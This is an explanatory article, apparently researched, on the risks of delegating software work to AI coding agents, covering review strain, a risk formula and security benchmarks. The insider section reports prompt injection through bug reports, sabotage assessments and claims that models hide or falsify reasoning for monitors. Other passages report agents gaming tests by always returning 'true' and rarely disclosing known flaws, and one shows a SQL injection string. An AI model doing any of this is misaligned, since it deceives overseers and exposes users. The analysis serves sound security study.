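# Is Delegating Software Development to AI Low Risk for an Organization?

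## How software work is handed to AI, and what low risk means

Software development is the work of writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. Until a few years ago, people typed nearly all of the code. Organizations now give much of that work to coding agents, which are AI models that can work over many steps to read a codebase (the files that make up a program), edit it, run commands and submit the result. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. Delegation here means that an AI system completes a software task and a person judges the result.

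Many organizations consider software development safe to delegate to AI. They reason that programs go through automatic tests before release, colleagues read each other's changes, and a team can undo a change that goes wrong. How well this reasoning holds depends on how much of the work an organization hands over, which of those checks still operate afterward, and what "low risk" means.

### Degrees of delegation

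At the lowest degree of delegation, a model suggests the next few lines while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. In a supervised task, which delegates more, the programmer describes a small job, then watches and corrects the agent as it edits files and runs commands. At the next degree, the agent works alone and submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes that someone or something must check before it joins the main codebase. A person then sees only the finished change. In the most automated pipelines, agents write the code, other agents review it, and software merges it without any person reading it.

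Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company moved along this scale. Its staff copied short snippets from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then used agents that could write whole files, and now use agents that run code and pass hours of work to other agents. The last two degrees have also begun to merge. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) describes agents that take over after a pull request is opened. They fix failed tests, act on reviewers' comments and resolve conflicts with other people's changes. Claude Ship can also approve pull requests under policies the team sets (TechRepublic, *Anthropic Claude Ship*, 2026).

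### The path of one change

Suppose a web shop wants to let customers download past invoices. The manager who writes the request could prevent a serious fault by stating that customers may open only their own invoices, but leaves this out because it seems obvious.

The agent reads the codebase and writes a page that takes an invoice number from the web address and returns the file. The page does not check who is asking, so a visitor who changes the number can get someone else's invoice. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. The agent might notice that the check is missing. A sandbox would not help, because it only restricts what the agent can read, change or reach while it works, and the flaw is in the code the agent delivers.

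The next step is testing. Tests are small programs that run the new code and compare the result with the expected one. The agent often writes these too. In this case it writes a test in which a customer downloads their own invoice, and the test passes. Tests catch the faults that their author thought of, and an author that omitted the ownership check from the page will probably omit it from the test too. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes one remedy, in which a second agent reads the changes before any pull request exists, without seeing the first agent's working history.

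Opening the pull request triggers required checks, called continuous integration (CI). Servers build the program, run the full set of tests, and often run static analysis, which searches the code for known kinds of fault without running it. A failure blocks the merge. Static analysis is good at finding faults that look the same in every program, but the invoice fault depends on what this shop intends, so a general tool may have no rule for it.

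Review is the step most likely to catch the problem with the invoice page, because the reviewer, whether a colleague or another AI system, can ask who is allowed to open the file. On the Claude Code team, according to Wang, several agents search each pull request for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and a separate security review follows. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier then assigns the change to a risk tier that requires approval from nobody, one person or two people, though changes to some parts of the codebase always need a person's approval. If the classifier puts the invoice page in the tier that needs no approval, only AI reviewers check it. Review has traditionally also kept the team familiar with its own program. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the team's statement that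 nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind. A reviewer without that picture is less likely to notice when a change conflicts with a distant part of the program.

Before a change is merged, a queue reruns the checks on the latest version of the codebase with the change applied. This catches pairs of changes that work separately and fail together, but it doesn't test for anything the earlier checks didn't.

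The build machine then downloads packages, which are ready-made code that the program depends on, usually from a public registry such as PyPI or npm. The invoice page, for example, might need a package to produce PDF files. This step adds code to the product that neither the agent nor the reviewer wrote. A list of approved packages, a file that fixes exact versions, or a scanner can stop a bad package. The agent may already have downloaded the same package while it was working, in which case a malicious package could have run before anyone saw the pull request.

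Release is the last step. A careful team hides the new function behind a flag, a switch that turns it on for chosen users, and lets employees try it first. The team then widens the release in stages while an engineer watches for errors, ready to switch the function off. This works well for faults that produce errors, but the invoice fault produces none because every download succeeds. A team can also reverse a code change far more easily than its effects. Once someone discovers the invoice fault, the team can remove the code in minutes, but it cannot recall the invoices that strangers have already saved.

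### How much organizations delegate now

Nobody has measured the share of the world's code that AI writes. The available figures count different things.

Some sources measure the share of code that AI writes. In *Cloud Next '26* (2026), an April announcement, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai put the AI-generated share of the company's new code at 75%, up from 50% the previous fall, and said that engineers approve it. The figure covers only Google and does not separate suggested lines from the work of agents. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites it as the share that agents generated, which is more than Google claimed. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's production codebase as of May 2026, up from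 low single digits in February 2025. Wang gives about 90% for the Claude Code product alone. Both companies sell coding agents and adopted them early, so their shares are probably near the top of the range. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) also reports a survey by the software firm Sonar, whose 1,149 respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. Because that estimate counts assisted code, it can include code that a person largely wrote.

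Writing code is also only part of the work. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026 on GitHub, the largest platform for hosting code, up from 17% in March. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, explains that this is a minimum, because GitHub counts only the agents it can detect. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) reports that the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author in a million critical open-source repositories rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. The two counts cover different dates and repositories and detect agents differently, but the gap suggests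 that delegation is less common in the shared code on which much other software depends than on GitHub as a whole.

Surveys measure how many developers use AI, not how much of their work they hand over to it. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers worldwide, found that 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells coding tools, but it weighted the sample to offset familiarity with its own products. The 90% includes developers who hand over one small task a week as well as those who hand over everything.

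These counts don't record whether a person read the code before it went live, though Google's does include an engineer's approval. By contrast, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) covers a survey, sponsored by a vendor of review software, in which 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on coding agents to review what those agents wrote.

### A formula for the risk

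A simple formula ties the parts of the question together. Over some period, such as a year:

Expected loss = N × p × (1 − d) × L

N is the number of changes, p is the share of them that contain a serious fault, and d is the share of those faulty changes that the checks catch before release. The escape rate, 1 − d, is the share of faulty changes that reach users. L is the average loss from one escaped fault. If a company makes 10,000 changes, 2% of them have a serious fault, and the checks catch 95% of those, then 200 changes are faulty and 10 escape. At an average loss of $20,000 each, the expected loss is $200,000.

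Delegation can change all four terms, most visibly N so far. According to Wang, the number of changes merged each day into Anthropic's main codebase rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports that the number of automated test jobs rose 25-fold in six months. If p, d and L stayed the same, the expected loss would grow in proportion to N.

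An organization can pay for more automated testing, but human attention is harder to expand. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that review used to keep up only because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, and that agents have reversed this. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides good evidence of the strain, using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. The extra revisions may mean that agents submit more faults or that reviewers check agents' work more closely. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, and the pattern alone does not show which is right.

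That ambiguity is part of a wider difficulty with p and d. An organization can count only the faults it catches and the escaped faults that somebody later notices, so a drop in reported faults may reflect better code or weaker detection.

L depends mostly on where the code runs. Engineers use the term "blast radius", which Osmani defines as what happens when a change breaks, from nothing in a private side project to lost money and exposed personal data in a large commercial system.

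L is also the term for which an average is most misleading. If 999 of 1,000 escaped faults cost $1,000 each and the other, a leak of the whole customer database, costs $50 million, the average is about $51,000, which is not the cost of any of them. A company that has had 100 such faults has about a 90% chance of not having had the expensive one. If it has not, it would estimate L from its own records as $1,000, about a fiftieth of the true average, and its managers would sincerely report that delegation had gone well.

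Even a correct average doesn't show how widely losses vary. A steady loss of $51,000 per fault is a cost of doing business, while a single loss of $50 million may end the business, but the formula gives both the same value. Faults that share a cause widen the spread further. If one model makes the same mistake in 40 services, the expected loss is no higher than for 40 unrelated mistakes of the same size, but an attacker who finds one can use them all in the same week. The formula fits deliberate harm worst, since whoever plants a fault can choose a place where L is high and d is low.

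### Three readings of "low risk"

People who call delegated software work low risk may be making any of three claims.

On the per-change reading, delegation is low risk if a change from an agent is no worse than the same change from a person. In the formula's terms, p × (1 − d) × L is no higher for the agent. Human programmers also write vulnerabilities, so an agent's code can meet this standard without being good. Researchers can test this by giving people and agents the same tasks. Figures from live projects are harder to interpret because agents and people may make different kinds of changes. Rojas notes that on GitHub, about 87% of pull requests that agents started touched several files, compared with 79% of the others.

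On the total-loss reading, low risk means that the organization as a whole loses no more than it did before delegating. This depends on N, so it can fail even when the per-change reading holds. Wang reports that from June to September 2026 the Claude Code team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. That is a clear improvement per change, but if the volume had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by a fifth (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The published figures do not show whether the number actually rose or fell, and reverts include only the faults that somebody noticed. A company might gladly accept a higher total loss in return for twice as much software. Delegation would then be worth the risk, but the risk would not be low on this reading.

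The worst-case reading is that no single failure, or chain of failures, can cause a loss larger than the organization can bear, so it concerns the upper limit of L. A good record does little to support this reading, for the reason given in the customer database example. Limits on which data, payment systems and credentials the code and the agent can reach do support it, as do backups that the agent cannot delete. The worst-case reading can hold where the per-change reading fails. For example, a careless agent cannot do much damage when it builds a prototype for a dozen users with no real data behind it. The reverse is also possible, because an agent that rarely errs can still do great damage if it has the power to change a bank's payment system.

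## Three views of the risk

People who disagree about delegation often mean different things by "low risk." Those who consider it safe usually judge risk per change, while critics who work on reliability and security judge it by total loss. Others worry most about the worst case, and want companies to treat a coding agent like an employee who could make a grave mistake or come under someone else's control. Some engineers hold parts of more than one view.

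### The low-risk view

Software is easier to check than most work because people can run a program and see whether it does what they wanted. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contrasts it with law, medicine and finance, where checking an agent's output may take considerable effort. The researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or editing a file) made by agents that customers had built on Claude. Nearly half were for software engineering. Only 0.8% of all the calls appeared irreversible, and Anthropic concluded that "most agent actions are low-risk and reversible". Claude judged each action in isolation, so the figure cannot show whether a series of reversible steps ends in something irreversible.

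The same study suggests that people adapt their supervision as they gain experience. Long-time users of Claude Code let it act without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, about twice the rate of new users, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary, though long-time users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

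Supporters add that good engineering controls work the same way whoever wrote the code. *Judgment is all you need* describes an organization in which most changes go live automatically once a colleague has reviewed and merged them. Releases became more reliable because the machine repeats every validation step each time, including the tedious ones. *The system around the code* (Siddiqi, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a well-known failure in July 2025, when an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's live database. Siddiqi objects to calling this an "AI problem" because the remedy was to keep development and live systems apart, which is basic engineering practice.

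People write flawed code too, and models keep improving. Majors (2026), a reliability engineer, argues in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less* that since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, AI has written code about as good as the median engineer's, at least for common patterns. That model is now a year old. Majors thinks colleagues who underestimated AI's progress once have less excuse for doing so again.

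Large firms that delegate most of their coding, such as Google and Anthropic, also continue to function. In *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time*, Majors cites the software company Fin, formerly Intercom, which tripled its merged pull requests per person in nine months while downtime fell by 35%. Fin reported these gains itself, and they came after 18 months of declining code quality. Majors attributes the gains to Fin's existing discipline as well as to AI.

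Some teams have stopped writing code altogether. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an OpenAI team that used agents to build an internal product of about a million lines in five months. People could review the agents' changes but did not have to, and agents often merged their own work. The team reasoned that when agents produce changes far faster than people can read them, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". It relied on other controls instead. Each agent ran its change in a separate copy of the product and could inspect the logs, custom checks blocked code that broke the design rules, and background agents looked for untidy code to repair. Lopopolo warns that other teams should not expect the same results without similar investment. Mistakes also do less harm in an internal test product than in a bank's software.

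The security software company StrongDM goes further with a rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that agents cheated on narrow tests, for instance by writing a function that always returned "true". The team therefore writes scenarios that describe what a user should be able to do, and often stores them outside the codebase so that an agent cannot rewrite them to suit its code. An AI model then judges how often the product would satisfy the user. The team runs thousands of these scenarios an hour against imitation versions of services such as Slack and Jira.

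Other supporters of delegation take a much more limited position. In *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor*, Nicholson (2025) reports that OpenAI's own engineers keep people accountable for every line they release. Osmani (2026), in *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, would give agents only as much autonomy as a team can easily and reliably verify. A nightly job that fixes one known kind of untidy code could run unattended, but changes to login or billing could not. These limits make delegation low risk for some software work, a narrower claim than the one many organizations rely on.

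### The accumulation view

Even if agents write code as well as people, a critic can expect more trouble because agents write far more of it while the hours available for review stay the same. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) gives the example of a team of eight whose members each start to produce three times as much code. With 40 hours a week for review, the team can spend half an hour on each of 80 changes, but only ten minutes on each of 240. Woodruff, a software architect who also teaches people to use AI coding tools, says that someone who approves 300 lines after ten minutes "has just clicked a button". Most teams start reviewing this way without deciding to, in part because reviewers aren't rewarded for sending back changes they can't explain.

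More review time would not solve the whole problem. Programmers who do not understand a system usually fail to change it, so writing code tests their understanding. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, points out that reviewing code does not test understanding in this way. If an agent's change already passes its automatic checks, a reviewer can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it. People tend to overestimate how well they understand the way things work, and language models write code that looks right even when it is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to check a machine's output too little, makes this worse. Spinellis draws these points from general psychology, including a study of how well students could explain sewing machines and can openers, so it is still unclear whether they hold for experienced code reviewers.

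The effects may take months to appear. Osmani uses the term "comprehension debt" for the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it anyone understands. For example, Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, ran a fully automated pipeline for about four months while nobody read the code. The pipeline failed, and finding the cause took painstaking manual debugging. OpenAI's team reported success after five months of similar work, so it is unclear from these two cases how long unread code remains workable.

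Small flaws can also multiply. Lopopolo found that agents copied patterns already in the codebase, including poor ones, and the OpenAI team at first spent every Friday cleaning up. Agents could spread vulnerabilities in the same way, which is the concern behind *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* by Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues. Even some enthusiasts therefore set limits. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, Osmani (2026) wants a person to think through possible attacks before anyone merges code that handles logins, payments, secrets or untrusted input.

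Woodruff also doubts that teams can always undo a mistake, and cites Microsoft's outage of November 2026. That July, Microsoft installed an update with a hidden bug on servers that direct traffic for its office software. The bug caused no problems for more than three months, until heavy traffic triggered it on a day when part of the system was already out of service. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, and the outage lasted almost 24 hours. Engineers could not fix the problem by reversing the latest release, because the faulty change was months old.

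Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the failure. Woodruff concedes that nobody can identify an outage caused by AI-written code, and that Amazon has denied a report of one. A supporter of delegation could cite the Microsoft case as evidence that careful human work is no safer. Woodruff argues from the same case that a process that already lets serious bugs through should not have to handle several times as many changes.

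An organization may be slow to notice any of this, because the people who benefit from fast delegation often do not deal with the consequences. Majors describes conference speakers who celebrate finishing a year's work in weeks while other teams at their companies spend months cleaning up. Responsibility can also become unclear. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that rules like StrongDM's invert the way people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation is not ready for the change.

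### The insider view

Security teams use the term "insider risk" for the harm that someone with legitimate access could do. Nadella (2026), the chief executive of Microsoft, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that companies should think of advanced AI models as insider risks. He does not claim that models are necessarily malicious, but any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be taken over by an attacker. When traditional software misbehaves, engineers can trace the behavior to a particular piece of code. They cannot do this with a model, yet companies give models sensitive data and let them take important actions.

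An outsider can control a coding agent without breaking into it. In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions where the agent will read them, such as in a bug report, so that the agent will follow them. Running the model on a company's own machines does not remove this danger. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nadella's proposal covers both closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Nadella adds that a supplier's assurances do not relieve the customer of responsibility.

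Companies already employ people who could do them great harm. They give each person an identity, limit what they can access and record what they do. Nadella wants the same for models, with the controls outside the model so that it cannot alter them. His aim is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". In the invoice example, the agent would have its own account and work with made-up invoices instead of customers' real ones. It could propose changes but could not merge them, edit the record of its actions or widen its own permissions. A different model would check the work, and an authorized person could stop the agent in the middle of a task. The company would test the whole arrangement against attacks and promptly tell the people affected if it failed.

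Better testing and review would not replace these limits. Nadella favors using models to check one another, but warns that a company can end up with one opaque system watching another. He also calls visible reasoning, the steps a model writes out to reach its answer, non-negotiable but not dependable enough on its own. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this approach because it sells the kind of security and management software the approach requires. But the central principle is much older than those products. Security engineers have held since the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass the mechanisms that enforce its permissions.

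Such limits are more important if a model might commit sabotage, or deliberate harm. AI developers have begun to assess this possibility for their own models. In its sabotage risk reports, Anthropic examines how a model could cause serious harm from inside the company, considering the model's tendencies, its abilities and the safeguards around it. Security teams assess employees in much the same way, by motive, means and opportunity.

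Some people close to the most advanced models are more worried. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources also say that training rewards can teach models to cheat, and that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

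The sources are anonymous, and they describe models that most organizations cannot yet use. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said that its responsibility extends to how it uses its own models. This supports the insider view, because a developer that reserves a powerful model for its own staff still gives the model inside access.

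### Six questions that divide the views

Majors suggests that colleagues who argue about releasing unread code should instead ask what would make a skeptic comfortable with it. The same approach works for the wider dispute, since a view that no result could change would do little to help an organization decide how much to delegate.

Supporters of the low-risk view should become less confident if current agents write worse code than people do on the same tasks and better models do not close the gap. The tasks should include unusual ones, since Majors claims parity only for common patterns. Holders of the accumulation view should change their minds only if escaped faults per change fell faster than the number of changes rose, so parity would not be enough. For the insider view, average code quality matters less than whether an outsider can make an agent write a flaw on demand. Its holders could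 worry somewhat less if determined attempts to do this kept failing.

An agent may also request a package that does not exist because the model invented its name, and an attacker can register that name. The low-risk view relies on lists of approved packages and fixed versions to prevent this, so it would be weaker if bad packages regularly got into companies that use both. Someone worried about accumulation would have less reason for concern if current models almost never invented names and chose neglected packages no more often than people do. Lopopolo describes agents that sometimes rewrote a small function instead of downloading a package, which brings in less outside code but leaves the company with more unread code of its own. On the insider view, the choice of packages would matter much less if a malicious package, once installed, could not reach passwords or send data out of the sandbox.

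There is already plenty of evidence about human reviewers, but it conflicts. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that researchers reach different answers about whether agents' pull requests get less independent review than people's, depending on whether they count the developer who launched the agent as an independent reviewer. They also used blog posts and forum threads to build a theory that the effect of AI depends on the reviewers' expertise and on how the team organizes review. The theory is based on what practitioners write, so its explanations still need to be tested.

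A more direct method is to plant known faults in changes and count how many the reviewers find. The low-risk view would be hard to defend if human reviewers missed many more faults at today's volumes than before and AI reviewers did not make up the difference. If human reviewers caught as many as before, the accumulation view would lose its main mechanism. Someone who holds the insider view would want some of the planted faults to be flaws that a skilled attacker had disguised as honest mistakes, and would trust review more if human reviewers caught those too.

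Intent is the hardest of the six to study. One well-documented case of an agent secretly planting a flaw during ordinary work, rather than in a test designed to provoke it, would undermine the belief that ordinary checks are enough. It would matter less to those who fear accumulation, whose argument doesn't depend on bad intent. They would have to change their priorities only if deliberate flaws escaped detection much more often than accidental ones or caused most of the losses. Nadella's argument doesn't depend on intent either, because an attacker can take over a well-behaved agent. Mills reports fears that do depend on intent, and a reliable way to find out what a model is trying to do, without relying on what it says, would answer many of them. A long period without detected sabotage would not answer them if models can hide what they do.

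How much damage an agent can do directly depends on its permissions, which vary between organizations. TinyFish's *Commit distance* notes that GitHub's cloud agent cannot merge its own pull request by default, but that administrators can loosen such safeguards. The same agent may therefore be low risk in one company and dangerous in another. Siddiqi's explanation of the Replit deletion implies a test of the low-risk view. If agents caused equally serious losses in companies that keep development and live systems apart, poor hygiene would no longer explain them. If the largest losses came from agents' actions on live systems rather than from flawed code that passed review, holders of the accumulation view should focus on access rather than review. Holders of the insider view could accept ordinary account limits as sufficient if agents under sustained attack stayed within them. Nadella expects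 more advanced models to need more advanced containment, so a good result for one generation might not hold for the next.

Automated checks matter most to teams that want to stop reading code. StrongDM's approach would fail if AI reviewers tended to miss the faults that AI coders make, or if agents learned to satisfy the hidden scenarios without giving users what they need. Critics who fear accumulation would need to see products whose code nobody reads stay reliable and easy to change for several years. Lopopolo acknowledges that the OpenAI team does not yet know how coherent its codebase will stay over that period. Under the insider view, the checks must catch flaws that an agent has hidden on purpose, even when the checker is a copy of the model that wrote the code. Nadella, who does not want any model to verify its own work, evidently does not expect checks to meet that standard.

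## Whether AI writes less secure code than people do

If risk is judged per change, delegation is low risk only if an agent's code is at least as secure as a person's. This is hard to check because insecure code usually works. Laboratory tests show that models often write insecure code when a task allows it, but those tests rarely include human programmers. A large comparison in public software projects found that agents' code was about as secure as people's or slightly more so, which is compatible with the laboratory results. Even so, a company that uses agents to produce much more code can end up with more vulnerabilities.

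### How working code can be insecure

Suppose the web shop's invoice page also lets customers search by reference number. The shop keeps its invoices in a database, and programs question databases in a language named SQL. When customer 4117 types MARCH-02, the page sends this query:

`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = 4117 AND reference = 'MARCH-02'`

The simplest way to write the page is to paste whatever the customer types between the quotation marks. This works for every honest customer. But someone who types `' OR '1'='1` turns the query into this:

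`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = 4117 AND reference = '' OR '1'='1'`

Because 1 always equals 1, the condition after the "OR" is always true, so the database now returns every invoice in the shop. Engineers call this attack SQL injection. The standard defense is to send the query with a placeholder for the customer's text and send the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as part of the command. The page finds the right invoice for MARCH-02 with or without this defense, so a test that searches for MARCH-02 passes even if the page is vulnerable.

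### Tests on single functions

The security company Veracode has tested models on choices like this since 2025, using a method described in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). A model receives an unfinished function (a small block of code that does one job) and a comment explaining what it should do. The model can finish the function securely or insecurely, and the instructions don't mention security. There are 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of flaw. A static analysis tool then scores the finished code.

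In July 2026, Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* put the average pass rate at 56%, up from 55% in the first report a year earlier. Of the 11 models new to the test, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%. Models that specialize in code did no better than general ones. Models that reason before answering averaged 56%, compared with 51% for the others.

Pass rates varied far more by type of flaw than by type of model. Models passed 87% of the tasks on encryption, where the danger is a weak method, and 83% of those on SQL injection. They passed only 15% of the tasks on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as a program in another visitor's browser. They passed 12% of those on log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's record of its activity. Pass rates also varied by programming language. In the spring, they were 62%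 for Python, 58% for C#, 57% for JavaScript and 29% for Java.

Veracode suggests that models learn whatever is most common in public code, including a lot of old, insecure Java. This explanation fits SQL injection less well, because Veracode also says that public code is full of queries built by joining strings, yet models usually avoid writing them. For cross-site scripting and log injection, Veracode proposes that models struggle to follow text from where a user enters it to where the program uses it. Training may also contribute to insecure code, because developers reward models for code that works, and the secure and insecure versions both work.

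In October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since the series began. The average rose to 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Veracode gave the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had recorded 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. The best score therefore rose by one percentage point in a year, or about one task in 80.

Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, broke the October gain down by flaw. Nearly all of the gain was in one kind of flaw, which by elimination must be log injection. The scores for SQL injection and encryption barely moved, and the score for cross-site scripting rose from 15% to 18%. If Veracode used the same tasks as before, that rise is about 11 more secure answers out of 360.

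Veracode publishes no human scores on the same tasks, so its results don't show that AI writes less secure code than people. They also don't show that 44% of all AI-written code was insecure in July, because Veracode chose tasks that have an insecure solution, and much ordinary code does not. The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026) overlooks this when it describes 40% to 45% of the code that assistants generate as vulnerable. Veracode also tested functions in isolation, whereas in a full program other code might already have made the user's text safe. Veracode sells tools that find such flaws, so it benefits from alarming results, though it publicized the improvement in October.

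### Tests on larger tasks

Agents usually take on larger jobs than writing a single function. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 392 tasks, each to write the part of a web application that runs on the company's servers. Each program was tested to see whether it worked and attacked to see whether it was secure. In the original results, 62% of the best model's programs were wrong or insecure, and on average about half of the working programs were insecure.

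Agents have improved since then, but many still produce working code that is insecure. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* tests whether the code agents write for real-world tasks works and whether it is secure. In April 2026, the best agent wrote working code for 84.9% of the tasks and secure code for 24%. By September, Compagna (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* that GPT-6 Astra wrote working code for 82.1% of the tasks and secure code for 34.1%, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.2% and 36.9%. The best security score had risen by about half in five months. If only working code can count as secure, almost 60% of GPT-6 Astra's working solutions were insecure. Endor Labs, like Veracode, sells security products.

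The tools an agent builds with also affect its security score. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had both agents build the same web application without specifying how to secure it, then ran 33 attacks against each version. The scores depended mostly on the framework, the ready-made foundation for the application. The study covered only 12 sessions, so it is weak evidence about either agent, but it suggests that much of the security of an agent's code comes from the tools it builds with.

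### Flaws copied from existing code

Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested how existing code influences agents by giving the agents the same task several times and changing only how secure the existing code was.

In one experiment, agents had to add a new web service to a project. The 96 tasks covered 24 services, each in four frameworks. The project already contained up to five finished services, which the new one did not need. The researchers prepared secure and insecure versions of each existing service that did the same job. Three agents attempted every task three times each with secure existing services, with insecure ones and with none. A new service counted as a success only if it worked and withstood a set of real attacks, such as attempts to read files outside its folder.

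The success rate was 3.4 percentage points lower on average with insecure neighbors than with no neighbors, and 4.4 points higher with secure neighbors. The difference between secure and insecure neighbors was therefore 7.8 points, even though the agents could have ignored the other services.

The other experiment used real projects written in C and C++, including the video software FFmpeg. These languages allow a program to read or write outside the memory set aside for it, which attackers can exploit. The researchers found 20 places where someone had once made this mistake, deleted the code there and asked agents to rewrite it. They prepared two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere followed a secure pattern, usually with a safety check, and one where it followed an insecure pattern. To test the agents' code, they built the program and ran it on an input known to trigger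 the original flaw.

In C and C++, the five agents' success rates were on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version. The drops ranged from 25 to 49 points, and the largest was GPT-5.6 Sol's, from 91% to 42%. The comparable figure for the web services is 7.8 points, because the 3.4-point drop is measured against a project with no neighbors. Sun and colleagues think the effect is larger in C and C++ because an agent has to read the surrounding code to complete the task.

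In one example of this copying, the agent had to write code that builds the path to a file in OpenSC, a program that works with smart cards. Another file in the project contained similar code. GPT-5.6 Sol included a check that the path would fit in memory when that file had one, and left it out when the file didn't.

Copying nearby code is usually good practice, since a team wants its program to be consistent. When the researchers asked agents to explain their flawed code, the agents cited similarly flawed code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. Insecure code nearby had little consistent effect when its flaws could not occur in the new service, so it did not make the agents careless in general.

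When the researchers told agents to follow the project's style, the gap in C and C++ widened to between 39 and 55 points. It narrowed to between 11 and 32 points when they warned agents not to copy bugs or gave a general reminder to write secure code. In the web services, the warning about bugs also reduced what agents gained from good examples. It seems to make agents rely less on existing code of any kind.

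When the researchers asked agents that had written flawed C or C++ whether their code contained any bugs, the agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9% of cases. Lack of knowledge is therefore not the main explanation for these flaws. Unless asked, the agents seldom mentioned them. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about 11.8% of its flawed solutions, Claude Opus 5 about 5.9%, and the other three agents never did. The researchers asked only agents whose code contained the flaw, so the result does not show how often an agent would report a bug that isn't there, which matters for any plan to use self-review as a safeguard.

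Flaws can spread this way. Suppose the web shop merges the invoice page that fails to check who is asking. Next month an agent adds a page for receipts and copies the invoice page's approach, including the missing check. A third agent, asked for a page of delivery notes, now finds two examples with the same flaw. In the web-service experiment, five insecure pieces of neighboring code did more harm than one when agents had instructions to follow the existing style. Sun and colleagues warn that the least careful contributor could set the standard for everyone, including the most capable agents.

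A rough calculation suggests how far this could go. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 9% of the time among secure examples and 58% of the time among insecure ones. Assume that these are the rates when none and all of the similar code is insecure, and that the rate rises in a straight line in between. If a share *s* of the existing code is insecure, new code is then insecure with probability 0.09 + 0.49*s*. As the agent adds more code, *s* moves toward the value at which new code is exactly as bad as old code:

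*s* = 0.09 + 0.49*s*, which gives *s* ≈ 0.18

On these assumptions, copying doubles the long-run share of insecure code from 9% to 18%, but security then stops declining. A project that started with more than 18% would improve. With the general security reminder, the same agent failed 0% of the time among secure examples and 32% among insecure ones, so the insecure share would shrink toward zero. These numbers are not forecasts, because the true relationship may not be a straight line and the tasks came from places where a flaw had already occurred. Still, a one-sentence reminder could help a lot, and so could fixing existing vulnerabilities before delegating new work, as the researchers advise.

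Sun and colleagues studied single changes and did not follow a project as flaws accumulated. People who join a project also copy nearby code, but the experiments had no human participants, so they cannot show whether agents do it more. Each C or C++ test looked for one known flaw, so an agent that avoided it could still have introduced another.

### Agents and people in public projects

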